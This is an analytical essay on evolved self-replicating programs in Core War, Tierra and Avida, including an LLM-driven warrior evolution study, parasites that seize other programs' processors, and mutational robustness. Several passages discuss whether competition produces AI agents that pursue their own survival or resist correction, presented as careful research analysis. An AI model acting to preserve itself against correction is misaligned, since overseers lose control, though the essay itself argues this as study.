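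MICE, the replicator in *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory*, won the first Core War tournament with nearly the opposite method. After making each new copy, it checks a counter that should be zero. If the counter holds anything else, perhaps because a bomb has hit it, the damaged copy's process continues into a DAT and dies, which leaves more turns for the undamaged copies. A warrior can therefore survive very well as a whole even though its individual copies do nothing to save themselves.

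### Coreworld without players

Rasmussen and colleagues used MICE as the starting program in some of their Coreworld runs. Coreworld has a memory of 3,584 cells, room for 220 instruction pointers, and no winners or losers. In the runs whose settings Rasmussen and colleagues list, each copied instruction had a 5% chance of changing into a random one. At that rate, the chance of copying all eight of MICE's instructions correctly is 0.95 to the power of eight, or about 66%. About a third of the copies therefore contain at least one error and normally cannot replicate.

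The errors also left many copies with a loop that still worked but copied the same instruction repeatedly. These loops filled long stretches of memory with that instruction, overwriting the working copies of MICE and eventually many of the loops too. In one run, after 145,000 updates, 1,323 cells held ADD instructions and only 78 pointers were still active, most of them stuck on instructions that jumped to themselves. Such collapses usually came when overwriting had nearly eliminated MOV, the only instruction that copies others.

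Adami later wrote that the populations died very quickly. This fits the self-copying programs in these runs, but not everything that followed them. Some runs settled into a mixture of MOV and SPL instructions, with more than 800 copies of each. The MOVs mostly copied MOVs and SPLs, and the SPLs sent pointers to both, so the mixture quickly covered up any random change and absorbed whatever it ran into. Overwriting therefore killed programs that needed their instructions in an exact order, but did much less harm to the mixture, which had no fixed sequence to disrupt. Ray gave Tierra write protection because he wanted to keep ordered programs.

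### Digital Red Queen

Random changes to Redcode rarely produce a better warrior, or even a working one. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to propose changes instead. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which is that species must keep evolving just to hold their own against evolving competitors.

The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. Its instructions contained a short Redcode manual and several example programs. It was asked either to write a new warrior or to mutate an existing one by changing its code in ways that might improve its performance. It received no battle results. Larger models did not do significantly better in preliminary tests.

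A run starts with a single warrior. In the first round, the system evolves a second warrior to beat it. In the next, it evolves a third to do well against both, and so on. Old champions stay unchanged. If the run uses the full history of opponents, a candidate in round five shares the memory with the starting warrior and the four champions since then.

Within a round, the system keeps an archive of warriors arranged on a grid by how many processes they create and how many memory cells they use. It repeatedly picks a warrior from the archive at random, has the language model change it and runs the result in battle. The new warrior goes into the grid square that matches its behaviour if that square is empty or holds a lower-scoring warrior. This keeps different kinds of warrior available, including weak ones that may be a single change away from being strong. When Kumar and colleagues put all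 warriors in one square, so that only the best survived, the results got worse, especially in later rounds.

The score depends on staying alive while others die. With N warriors and a time limit of T steps, the simulator hands out N/T points at every step and divides them equally among the warriors still running:

score = sum, over every step at which the warrior is alive, of (N / T) ÷ (number of warriors alive)

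In a battle between two warriors with the usual limit of 80,000 steps, each gets 1 point if both survive to the end. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner gets 0.5 points for the first half and 1 for the second, totalling 1.5, and the loser gets 0.5. Kumar and colleagues averaged each warrior's score over 20 battles with different starting positions.

### From specialists to generalists

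The first experiment used only one round per run. Kumar and colleagues evolved an opponent for each of 294 warriors written by people, with 1,000 attempted changes per run.

| Warriors | Share of the 294 human warriors defeated | Share defeated or tied |
|---|---|---|
| One warrior from the language model, without evolution (average) | 1.7% | – |
| The model's best of eight attempts, as a group | 22.1% | – |
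| All the evolved warriors, as a group | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| One evolved warrior (average) | – | 27.9% |

The group results count a human warrior as beaten if at least one warrior in the group beats it. Together, the evolved warriors therefore beat nearly every human warrior, but a typical one beat little more than a quarter of them. The evolved warriors had adapted to the one program they had trained against.

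Kumar and colleagues ran the full procedure from 96 different human warriors to see whether a changing set of opponents would help. They measured generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that a warrior defeats or ties with. Average generality rose over the rounds, even though each run started with one human warrior and drew all later opponents from its own champions. It rose even when candidates faced only the previous champion. One of the warriors that Kumar and colleagues print defeats 80% of the human warriors and ties with another 4%.

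Including more past champions as opponents mainly reduced circular results, in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Kumar and colleagues counted 77% fewer of these three-warrior cycles when each round included up to ten previous champions instead of one. A new warrior that has to beat only the last champion can do so with a method that would lose to the champion before that.

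On average, warriors that created many processes and used little memory scored highest, probably because an opponent has to stop every process. Among warriors that created few processes, those that used more memory did better.

### Similar results from different code

Warriors from the 96 separate runs behaved more alike as the rounds went on. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all 317 human-written warriors, and these lists of scores grew more similar across runs. The warriors' code did not grow more similar, at least according to a text-embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers.

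Kumar and colleagues compare this with convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar traits, such as eyes, by different routes. The trend is weak and visible only across many runs together. If it continued along the fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Each run also changed more slowly as it went on, partly because of the method, since adding one opponent to a list of ten makes less difference than adding one to a list of two.

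The measure of behaviour is also fairly coarse, since it records only which opponents a warrior does well against. A bomber and a replicator with the same scores would count as behaving identically. The measure of code may treat two programs that work in the same way as different because their text differs. Still, a simple linear model using only the code embedding could account for about 46% of the variation in generality among warriors it had not seen. So there is good evidence that separate runs tended towards similar results, but weaker evidence that they found the same way of fighting.

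### Where the aim of surviving comes from

*Digital Red Queen*, a web page by Sakana AI, which carried out the work with MIT, predicts that AI systems will inevitably compete with one another as more of them come into use. It presents Core War as a safe place to study what might happen. Clark goes further in *Import AI 440*, a newsletter on AI research, and expects the world to look "a lot like Core Wars", with millions of AI agents improving under competitive pressure.

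The warriors are ordinary Redcode programs of at most 100 instructions, although Clark describes them as agents based on language models that fight one another. The language model finishes its work before a battle begins, and a warrior cannot consult it, learn from a defeat or represent the possibility of losing. These battles provide no direct evidence about whether language models themselves evolve under competition.

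The score rewards warriors for every step they stay alive, and rewards them more when their opponents are dead. Survival was therefore a goal that Kumar and colleagues set from the start, rather than a tendency the warriors developed unasked. Evolution contributed ways to survive, such as creating many processes or combining replication with bombing, though some of these may have come from the example programs in the model's instructions or from Redcode in its training data.

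Dying in battle does not remove a warrior from the experiment. The simulator loads the same code again for the next battle, and a champion remains on the list of opponents however often it loses. Staying alive matters only because the score counts it, much as distance matters for a robot scored on how far it walks. If the score had rewarded stopping early, the same procedure would presumably have produced warriors that run a DAT on their first turn.

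The score also follows Core War's rule that a warrior survives as long as it has a running process. If an Imp completely overwrites a Dwarf, and the Dwarf's process then runs as a second Imp, the two warriors tie and each gets 1 point. Selection on this score therefore favours warriors whose processes keep running, whether or not any of their code is left.

A better test would leave survival out of the score. An experimenter could reward warriors for the number of cells that contain a certain value at the end of a battle, and check whether they evolved defences anyway. They might well, since a warrior that dies early has less time to write. If they did, survival would have emerged as a means to something else, which is closer to what people fear from AI agents. It would still be a product of selection among programs, and no warrior would have worked out that it needed to stay alive.

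## Parasites and seized control in Tierra and Avida

Programs in Core War overwrite each other. Tierra prevented this with write protection, but some of its programs still evolved ways to take over each other's processors.

### How the ancestor copies itself

Tierra's soup holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program in it has its own simulated processor, with an instruction pointer, a small stack and four registers that each store one number. Ray started his runs with a single program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. He wrote it to debug the simulator and gave it no ability except self-copying, as he explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*.

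Because Tierra's instructions contain no numbers, they refer to places in memory by patterns, which Ray calls templates. Two of the 32 instructions, written as 0 and 1, do nothing when they run and serve only to spell out templates. For example, a jump followed by 0001 makes the system search in both directions for the nearest 1110, the same pattern with each 0 and 1 swapped, and move the pointer there. The search generally covers 200 to 400 instructions and doesn't stop at the edge of the program.

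The ancestor copies itself in five steps:

1. It searches backwards for 1111, which marks its beginning, and forwards for 1110, which marks its end.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length, 80. One register now holds its starting address and another its length.
3. It asks the operating system for a block of 80 free cells, which only it may write to.
4. It calls its copy procedure, marked 1100. The procedure copies one instruction at a time from the address in the first register until it has copied the number in the second, then returns.
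5. It runs a "divide" instruction. The new program gets its own processor, and the parent loses write access to the new block.

The ancestor then goes back to step 3 without measuring itself again, because the registers still hold the right numbers. The first copy takes 839 instructions and each later one takes 813. After about 400,000 instructions, the soup contains roughly 375 programs.

### The reaper queue

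Once memory is 80% full, the reaper starts removing programs from the top of its queue. New programs join at the bottom. When the reaper removes a program, it takes away the program's processor and its claim to the memory, but it leaves the code in the soup until another program writes over it.

A program generally rises through the queue as the ones above it die. It also moves up one place whenever one of its instructions produces an error, such as a jump whose template has no match, unless the program above has made more errors. It moves down one place when it successfully runs either of two error-prone instructions, unless it has made more errors than the program below.

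The queue penalises errors and also favours programs that copy themselves before they reach the top. In a newly filled soup, most programs make only one copy before they die, so delaying death even briefly could be valuable.

A program could delay its removal by repeatedly running the two difficult instructions. Ray reports no program that evolved to do this or to exploit the queue in any other way. This is weak evidence that none did, since he examined few of the evolved programs closely.

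The Tierra manual, *Tierra.doc 17-3-98 documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (Ray, 1998), describes a safeguard that stops a program from requesting a block of memory larger than a set multiple of its own size, three in the sample settings. Without this limit, a mutant could request the entire soup, and the reaper would kill many programs to free the space, even if the mutant never wrote to any of them. Ray does not say whether this ever happened, or whether a mutant would have gained from it.

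He does document a program that exploited the system for allocating processor time. In one run, each program received time equal to the size of its memory block. After fifteen billion instructions, the soup contained a program 36 instructions long that reserved 72 cells for each offspring, and so received twice as much time as it would have with a 36-cell block. Its copying loop counted down by two for each instruction it copied, so it stopped at the end of the real code instead of the end of the block.

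### A parasite from one changed bit

Ray names each type of program by its length and three letters, so the ancestor is 80aaa. The first parasite he describes, 45aaa, can arise from the ancestor when a single bit changes.

The bit is in the template that marks the copy procedure. If the third digit of 1100 changes, the template becomes 1110, which also marks the end of the program. The forward search in step 1 then stops at this template, and the program calculates its length as 45. It reserves 45 cells, and its offspring receives only the first 45 instructions, without the copy procedure.

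According to Ray's listing of the code, the mutant parent must also depend on a neighbour, because its own call still searches for 1100 and the mutation removed its only copy of that pattern.

The offspring, 45aaa, is a parasite that cannot copy itself alone. When it calls for a copy procedure, the search continues into neighbouring programs, and the pointer goes to the nearest 1100 within range, where the neighbour, or host, has a working copy procedure. The parasite's processor registers still hold the parasite's address and length, so the host's procedure copies the parasite. A return instruction then takes the next address from the parasite's stack and sends the pointer back to the parasite's own code.

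The manual includes a snapshot of this process. A 45aaa program is running part of another program's code, with its instruction pointer 23 instructions before the start of its own code and seven instructions left to copy. The return address on its stack points to the divide instruction, 33 places into its own code.

Ray reports in *parasites* (1996) that parasites can replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts because they have only about half as much to copy. Parasites don't use the host's processor or change its code, so they harm it only by competing for space and processor time.

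Parasites also limit their own spread. When they have displaced most of the hosts, many of their calls fail because no copy procedure is within range. These failures count as errors, which move the parasites up the reaper queue, and they die. The hosts then recover, followed by the parasites, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

### Resistance and tests in pairs

In many runs, programs of 79 instructions dominated the soup for long periods, during which parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. To test whether these programs were resistant to parasites, Ray placed selected programs together in an otherwise empty soup. He switched off mutation and, when parasites were present, allowed only offspring identical to their parents. He needed the second restriction because parasites copy inaccurately and can mix pieces of different programs, which is enough to keep evolution going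 without mutation.

| Programs placed together | Result |
|---|---|
| 45aaa alone | It cannot replicate |
| 45aaa and the ancestor | Both persist in a stable cycle |
| 45aaa between two copies of 79aab | The parasite reproduces a little, then disappears |
| 51aao and 79aab | Both persist in a stable cycle |
| Each of fourteen other 51-instruction programs and 79aab | None of the fourteen can invade |

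The parasite 51aao is a direct descendant of 45aaa, with one instruction replaced by seven others. These tests are good evidence that 79aab resists 45aaa and that 51aao gets round the resistance, because nothing could evolve during them. They don't show how either program does this, and Ray doesn't identify the mechanism of resistance. He also could not tell where the seven new instructions came from.

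When programs that could all replicate alone were tested against each other, small differences in length mattered little. Programs of 79 instructions coexisted with programs of 80 or 81, but drove one of 93 to extinction after about six million instructions had run. A program of 89 instructions died out in under a million, much sooner than expected from its length, because it ran about 40% more instructions than normal to make a copy.

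Ray also split the ancestor by hand into two overlapping programs, one of 46 instructions and one of 64. Neither could replicate alone, but both could replicate together because each supplied code that the other lacked. He did not know whether such a pair had ever evolved.

In another experiment, Ray put hosts of twenty different sizes in one soup. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest sizes were left. When he repeated the run with the parasite 45aaa added, fifteen host sizes survived alongside it. Ray compares the parasite to a keystone species in ecology, one whose presence keeps many others from dying out. He reports only one run of each kind, though, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

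### How the hyper-parasite takes over a processor

Resistance kept parasites from reproducing. Other programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, used the parasites' processors to make more copies of themselves. His example, 80gai, is as long as the ancestor but differs from it in 19 instructions. The relevant changes are that its copy procedure ends with a jump into its own reproduction loop instead of a return, and that it measures itself again after every copy.

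When a parasite calls this copy procedure, the following happens:

1. The parasite's pointer enters the hyper-parasite's code, and the copying loop runs with the parasite's address and length.
2. The procedure does not return. The jump at its end keeps the pointer inside the hyper-parasite.
3. The pointer reaches the code that measures the hyper-parasite. This code writes the hyper-parasite's address and length into the registers of whichever processor is running it, in this case the parasite's.
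4. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

The parasite's code is still in memory, unaltered, but the parasite's processor no longer runs it. In Core War, a Dwarf's process also spreads an Imp's code, but only after the Imp has overwritten the Dwarf.

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. They gain an extra processor when a parasite runs their code, but they can replicate without it, so they are not parasites in the sense used here.

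### Why write protection did not prevent the takeover

A hyper-parasite can take control of a parasite without writing to its memory. The parasite's next action depends on its instruction pointer and registers, and Tierra doesn't protect either from the code that the parasite's processor runs. The pointer moves to the nearest matching template, even if it belongs to another program, and the instructions it reaches there can change the registers.

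Write permission also belongs to the processor, regardless of whose code it is running. When the parasite's processor runs the hyper-parasite's code, it can therefore copy that code into a block it has reserved, even though the hyper-parasite's own processor could not write there. Write protection keeps neighbours from overwriting the parasite's code, but it does not prevent the parasite's processor from building copies of a neighbour.

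A Core War vampire also captures its opponent's processes, but it has to scatter jump instructions around memory first. A hyper-parasite in Tierra doesn't need to do this, because the parasite's own call brings the parasite's instruction pointer to it.

Ray could have blocked this route with optional settings, described in the manual, that stop programs from reading or running each other's code. The version he distributed has only write protection switched on. Each check slows the simulator, and he thought people were unlikely to use the other settings. If Tierra had stopped programs from running each other's code, 45aaa could not have used a host's copy procedure, and the hyper-parasite would have had no visiting instruction pointers to capture.

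### Cooperation and cheating

After the hyper-parasites had eliminated the parasites, most programs in the soup were closely related. Programs of 61 instructions then took over that could replicate only in groups. One of them, 61acg, fails alone because it jumps to a template at its end instead of returning to its beginning. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the search finds the template at the end of that neighbour first. The pointer then runs off the end of the neighbour and arrives at the beginning of 61acg.

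Ray suggests that selection favoured this arrangement because it allowed the programs to be shorter. They are 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because their templates have three digits instead of four. Only eight three-digit templates exist, and the programs can use some of them for two purposes by catching each other's jumps.

The manual describes a second group-living type, in which the template at the end of one program and the template at the start of the next together form the pattern that marks the end. This works only if the two programs touch, whereas the first method allows a gap between them. Ray thinks this explains why the first method prevailed.

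A program of 27 instructions, 27aab, could sit between two of the 61s and intercept the pointer as it passed from one to the other. It put its own address and length in the registers, then sent the pointer into the next program, past the code that would have measured that program. The next program's copying code then copied 27aab. The hyper-parasite used the same method but was three times as long. The method worked for 27aab because the 61s had come to depend on each other's code to find their own beginnings.

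### How far the Tierra results reach

The arms race lasted about a billion instructions. According to the manual, this was the only run that Ray had analysed closely enough by 1998 to reveal its details. The manual lists a different program, 70aaw, as the run's first hyper-parasite, and dates it to when the main parasite had 31 instructions. It is therefore safer to treat 45aaa, 79aab, 51aao and 80gai as examples of their types than as a series in which each program evolved in response to the one before.

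Ray gives broader support for the general pattern in *immunity* (1996). He describes hosts and parasites repeatedly gaining and losing the advantage, with parasites usually returning some time after the hosts became resistant, but he doesn't say how many runs followed this pattern.

Ray told *Messenger*, a University of Delaware magazine, that he "had no idea" any of these types would appear, but his design made parasites easy to produce. He wrote the ancestor with a separate copy procedure that other programs could call, and the templates that mark this procedure and the end of the program differ by only one digit. If they had differed by two, the same shortened offspring would have required two mutations. Unlike the replicators in BFF soups, which arose from random bytes, Tierra's parasites descended from a working replicator that Ray had designed.

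The programs also contain no information about their victims. 45aaa calls a host's copy procedure with the same instructions the ancestor uses to call its own. Ray suspects that parasites scramble code because they cannot tell a living program from a dead or half-copied one. The hyper-parasite doesn't detect parasites either. It runs the same loop when alone, and captures any processor whose pointer enters that loop.

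The capture therefore produces more hyper-parasites, but it doesn't defend the one that makes it. The parasite wasn't going to damage the hyper-parasite's code, and the capture does nothing to protect that copy from the reaper. The persistence of a lineage is the meaning of self-preservation that fits best here.

### Infection in Avida

Ray's account of one run cannot show how often parasites change the course of evolution or what would have happened without them. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) compared 50 Avida populations of hosts and parasites with 50 of hosts alone.

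Programs in Avida normally can't access one another's code, so this version of the platform has a built-in rule for infection. Hosts obtain the resource they need to reproduce by performing at least one of nine logic functions on binary numbers. A parasite can infect a host if both perform at least one of the same functions, even if their code for it is entirely different. The system then gives the parasite 80% of the host's processor time, which the parasite uses to run its own copying code. A parasite in Tierra instead runs its host's copying code on its own processor.

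A host can avoid infection only by switching to functions that the parasites around it do not perform. If it gave up every function, it could not reproduce.

Zaman and colleagues measured a function's complexity by the smallest number of NAND operations it requires, NAND being the only logic operation in the programs' instruction set. The simplest functions, NOT and NAND itself, require one. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they agree. It requires five NAND operations, and the shortest program that performs it uses nearly 20 instructions that all have to work together. Programs earned no extra reward for performing harder functions.

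Every host population began with a single program that could only perform NOT. In the populations with parasites, the researchers added 400 parasites soon after the start, and these could also only perform NOT. Each run lasted 500,000 updates, where one update is the time an average host takes to execute 30 instructions.

By the end, hosts had evolved EQU in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Complexity also rose a little without parasites, which Zaman and colleagues attribute to a random walk with a lower limit. A host can't become simpler than NOT and still reproduce, so from there random change can only increase complexity.

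### Why parasites made hosts more complex

EQU gives a host no protection against a parasite that can perform EQU, and no more protection than NAND against one that can perform neither. An arms race in which harder functions give better protection therefore does not explain the result. Hosts and parasites could have gone back and forth between NOT and NAND. In most runs the first new function to appear was NAND, which is no more complex than NOT.

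Zaman and colleagues found a better explanation in the number of functions that hosts and parasites performed. Most hosts performed only one, since each additional function would expose them to more parasites. Parasites often performed four or five, so they could still infect hosts that went back to a function their ancestors had abandoned. The researchers call this the parasite population's "memory", although no individual parasite remembers anything. As parasites came to perform more of the easy functions, the hosts that escaped were increasingly those that performed a new, usually harder one.

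Several further experiments changed what the parasites could do.

| Parasites in the experiment | Complexity of the hosts at the end |
|---|---|
| None | Low |
| Evolving along with the hosts | Highest |
| Removed halfway through | In between |
| Kept in the mixture present halfway through an earlier run | In between |
| Changing exactly as in an earlier run, whatever the hosts did | In between |
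| One mutant host and one mutant parasite selected in turn | About the same as with no parasites |

In the last experiment, the most direct test of the explanation, Zaman and colleagues picked a single host mutant that could resist the current parasite, then a single parasite mutant that could infect that host, and so on for 50 rounds. Attack and defence still alternated, but without a population, older types of host could not survive and keep broadly infectious parasites useful. Complexity stayed about as low as it had without parasites, which is strong evidence that repeated attack and defence were not enough to increase it.

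The experiments with parasites from earlier runs suggest that the parasites also had to respond to the hosts they currently faced. The version that replayed earlier changes is weaker evidence for this, because parasites died out in 30 of its runs, compared with 12 when both sides evolved. Complexity may therefore have been lower partly because some hosts no longer had any parasites to escape. In the version with a fixed mixture of parasites, they died out in only three of 49 runs, and complexity was still well below the level reached when both sides evolved.

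Parasites could also push hosts towards simpler functions. When Zaman and colleagues started with hosts that performed only EQU, complexity at first dropped quickly, because hosts could escape the parasites by performing simpler functions. It levelled off once the hosts ran out of easy alternatives, at about the same level as in the runs that began with NOT.

### How host lineages lasted

Parasites also allowed more host lineages to survive side by side. Zaman, Devangam and Ofria had already studied this effect in Avida in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity in Digital Organisms*. In the 2014 experiments, the last common ancestor of the hosts alive at the end of a run typically dated from about 70% of the way through without parasites, and from the first 3% with them. This fits Ray's test with twenty sizes of host and is based on many more runs.

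The platform sets the rules of infection, so these experiments cannot show whether parasites would have evolved their own way to take a host's processor time. The 80% share is a setting, and a parasite has no access to the host's code. As in Tierra, a parasite needs no model of its host, because the platform checks whether the two have a function in common.

The hosts had no way to remove a parasite once it had infected them, but over the generations the effect of mutation on their offspring changed. Zaman and colleagues tested every possible change of a single instruction in the most common host from each population. Changes that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. They were still more common in those hosts when the researchers compared only hosts that performed exactly the same functions.

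A host with this kind of code is no safer from infection than any other host that performs the same function, but its offspring are more likely to perform a different function and so escape the parasites that infected their parent. These lineages lasted partly because their code was easy to change, which is nearly the opposite of a program protecting its code from change.

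## Evolved robustness to mutation

In Avida, parasites selected for hosts whose offspring easily switched to a different function. Frequent random mutation can instead favour code that keeps doing the same thing after parts of it change. Selection can even replace a fast-copying program with a slower one if enough of the slower program's mutants still work.

### How a slower program can win

Suppose each program leaves w offspring per generation and then dies. Copying introduces an average of U mutations per offspring. A fraction v of all possible mutations is harmless and, to keep the calculation simple, the rest are fatal.

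An offspring then has U(1 − v) fatal mutations on average. If mutations strike independently, the chance that it has none is exp(−U(1 − v)). The number of working offspring per program is therefore

effective growth = w × exp(−U(1 − v))

For example, a fast program might have w = 2.0 and v = 0.3, while a robust one has w = 1.5 and v = 0.7.

| Mutations per offspring (U) | Growth of the fast program | Growth of the robust program |
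|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| 0.72 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.82 |

The two are equal when 2.0/1.5 = exp(0.4U), which gives a U of about 0.72. Above that rate the robust program wins, although a working copy of the fast program still makes a third more offspring. A population shrinks even without a competitor when its value falls below 1, which happens at a U of about 0.99 for the fast program and about 1.35 for the robust one.

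*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) uses the same formula in different notation. It traces the neglect of this effect to a 1966 result by Kimura and Maruyama that mutation lowers a population's average fitness by a factor that depends only on the mutation rate. This is true only if the fastest copier has no harmless mutations. If v is zero for both programs, the formula multiplies both copying rates by exp(−U), so the faster program wins at every mutation rate.

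A robust program can also spread from a single mutant. According to Wilke and Adami, such a mutant has a chance of taking over whenever its descendants as a group would outgrow the established population, and its own copying rate has little effect on that chance.

### Survival of the flattest

Wilke and Adami describe a 2001 Avida experiment, which they published with three colleagues, as a test of this idea. The group evolved each of forty strains for 1,000 generations under two conditions that differed only in the mutation rate. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas, in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, give the rates as 0.5 and 2 mutations per program per generation.

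The programs that had evolved at the low mutation rate tended to copy faster. The group chose the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed to compete against each other. In every pair, the program from the low rate was at least 50% faster, and in two pairs it was more than ten times faster. Each contest started with equal numbers of the two programs in a population of 3,600, and the group repeated the contests at different mutation rates.

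In all 12 pairs, the faster program won at low mutation rates, and the slower one drove it to extinction at high rates. The switch occurred between about 0.9 and 3.6 mutations per program, and at 1.25 or below in seven pairs. The name "survival of the flattest" comes from picturing fitness as a landscape. The fast program is on a tall, narrow peak, where most steps lead sharply down, and the slower, more robust program is on a lower, flatter one.

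Even if every mutation were fatal to the faster program, a fraction exp(−U) of its offspring would have no mutations. A tenfold advantage in speed therefore cannot disappear until U exceeds about 2.3, however robust the slower program is. Two pairs switched at about 3.6 and the rest at 2.25 or below, as one would expect if those two were the pairs with the tenfold difference.

The exact switching points are less certain than the reversal itself. Avida gives each program a provisional fitness at the start so that they don't all begin copying at once. The 2001 experiment used one random set of these values for all the contests within a pair. When Comas and colleagues drew new values for every run, the average switching point in populations of 3,600 rose from about 1.4 to 2.0. The switching point rose in eight pairs, stayed the same in two and fell from 3.5 to 0.5 in one, while the remaining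 pair showed no clear pattern. The fall to 0.5 is puzzling because robustness alone could not overcome a large difference in speed at such a low mutation rate.

Mutation was much rarer than this early in a Tierra run. At Ray's usual settings, the ancestor's offspring had an average of 0.03 to 0.08 copying errors each. At those rates, a program that no copying error could harm would grow only 3 to 8% faster than one that every error killed.

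### How programs become robust

In 2003, Wilke and Adami wrote that they did not have a good understanding of what makes a digital organism robust. Unused code may contribute, but it isn't necessary, since programs of fixed length also become more robust at high mutation rates. These programs usually copy more slowly as a result. Wilke and Adami suggest that they gain redundancy and lose highly optimised routines. But the trade-off between speed and robustness isn't universal. In the Z80 soup, the replicators with the shortest copying routines tolerated mutation best and displaced the others.

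Robustness can increase even among programs that copy equally fast. For example, a program might have three working versions, A, B and C. A single mutation can turn B into A or C, but A and C can each turn only into B. All other mutations are fatal, so more of B's mutated offspring survive.

The long-run share of each version can be calculated from a matrix that records which versions are one mutation apart. In this example, B ends up as about 41% of the population, and the average program has 1.41 working neighbours. If all three versions were equally common, B's share would be a third and the average would be 1.33. Wilke and Adami review the general result that a large population gathers where working versions are most densely connected.

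### Robustness in small populations

This last process needs a population large enough to contain several versions at once. In a very small population, one version often takes over by chance before the difference in robustness matters. *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations* (Bloom, Lu and colleagues, 2007) reports that real enzymes became more robust in a larger population than in a smaller one at the same mutation rate.

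Elena, Wilke and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of population size and mutation rate on the evolution of mutational robustness*, evolved 160 populations in Avida and found that robustness tended to rise with mutation rate but fall with population size. The fall was partly because fitter programs were less robust. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* also reports more robustness at high mutation rates, but no direct effect of population size. The effect of mutation rate is therefore well supported, but the effect of population size probably depends on what else differs between the populations.

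Small populations are also vulnerable to genetic drift, in which chance can allow a slightly slower program to replace all the others. Repeated replacements of this kind can reduce a population's fitness. In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, LaBar and Adami tested whether programs evolve protection against this decline. They evolved 100 Avida populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000, then took the most common program from each and tested all 1,250 of its possible single mutations.

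| Effect of a mutation | Share in programs from small populations (median) | Share in programs from large populations (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% |
| Lowers fitness by less than 5% | 11% | 31% |
| Lowers fitness by 5% or more, but is not fatal | 8% | 5% |
| Fatal | 33% | 37% |

The average mutant kept about 61% of its parent's fitness whether the parent came from a small or a large population, so neither group was more robust by that measure. But when LaBar and Adami ran the programs in populations of 50 for 1,000 generations, those from small populations typically lost 1% of their fitness and those from large populations lost 6%. The programs from small populations lost less because few of their mutations were slightly harmful, the kind that drift can spread.

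LaBar and Adami argue that this protection is not an adaptation, because the protected programs don't outcompete the others. A small population can evolve a program in which many of the possible mutations are slightly harmful, but it soon loses the fitness it gained through drift. It can keep its fitness only if its programs have few such possible mutations. To test this, they repeated the small-population runs with all harmful mutations blocked. The resulting programs were fitter, but they lost 5% of their fitness in the drift test, compared with 1% for the programs from the original runs.

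A beneficial mutation that also halved the chance of harmful but non-fatal mutations spread in 22 of the small populations and four of the large ones. Each also made fatal mutations more common. This can help a lineage because a dead mutant leaves no offspring, while a slightly slower one may replace the whole population. The Core War replicator MICE benefits similarly because its damaged copies quickly kill their own processes.

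### When selection lowers the mutation rate

A lineage can also lose fewer offspring by copying more accurately. In the growth formula, this lowers U instead of raising v. If two programs have the same w and v, the one with the lower U grows faster, at least until a useful mutation appears. However, a lineage that never mutates cannot improve, so the mutation rate that is best now may be poor in the long run.

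In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008), Clune, Misevic and colleagues measured this conflict in Avida. They doubled a program's running speed for each of 77 logic functions it performed, and let populations evolve for about 15,000 generations. Among the fixed mutation rates they tried, about 4.6 mutations per program gave the highest final fitness.

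They then let offspring inherit their parents' mutation rate, with small random changes. Whether the rate started at 10 or at 0.001, it ended far below 4.6. In the populations that started at 10, it fell past the best rate. Typical final fitness was about 40,000 times the ancestor's in those populations and about 17 times in the ones that started at 0.001, compared with nearly 300 trillion times at the best fixed rate.

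Programs that did not mutate had a short-term advantage. When Clune and colleagues had them compete against otherwise identical programs with a mutation rate of 4.6, the non-mutating programs eliminated the others within 40 generations in all 50 runs.

Clune and colleagues suspected that mutation rates evolved below the best value because useful mutations took so long to appear. A program often has to pass through worse versions before it reaches a better one, a stretch biologists call a fitness valley. To test this, they built a simpler version of Avida in which they could set the width of the valley. Mutation rates evolved close to the best value when there was no valley or a narrow one, but fell far below it when the valley was wide.

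In one set of 250 contests, a lineage with the best mutation rate for that landscape competed with one whose rate was a quarter as high. The low-rate lineage won 24 times. It won none when one program from the other lineage started on the far side of the fitness valley, which removed the wait to cross it. This is good evidence that selection lowered mutation rates because the harm from mutation came sooner than the benefit.

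Accurate copying is closer to resisting alteration than robustness is, because it prevents changes to the code. But in these experiments the platform attached a mutation rate to each program as a number, so no program had to evolve a routine for checking its copies or spend time running one. The short-term advantage might still matter for other systems that can change their own mutation rate, including language models.

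### Tierra communities that died

U also depends on length, since a longer program has more instructions to miscopy. In some Tierra runs, Ray gave each program processor time in proportion to its length, so that long programs had no automatic disadvantage. He reports that after hundreds of millions of executed instructions or more, programs of 400 to 800 instructions abruptly replaced programs of about 80.

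Two of these communities later died out, both soon after the most common program length had risen from the 400s to between 700 and 1,400. In one, the last few replicators produced offspring that could not copy themselves. Ray had not lowered the mutation rate as the programs grew, and he suggests that they became too long to copy accurately.

This is plausible at Tierra's usual mutation rates. A program of 700 to 1,400 instructions has between 0.3 and 1.4 copying errors per offspring, compared with less than 0.1 for the ancestor. If long programs need about ten steps to copy each instruction, as the ancestor did, background mutation adds roughly as much again. Populations in the example with the fast and robust programs begin to shrink at similar mutation rates, although the values of w and v in Tierra were certainly different.

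Drift may have contributed too. The soup had room for only about 20 to 45 programs of this length, so harmful mutations could have spread by chance. Ray does not separate the two causes. He mentions another community that died abruptly when the mutation rate rose to a high level, which supports the role of mutation but is only one case.

### Whether robustness protects against attack or correction

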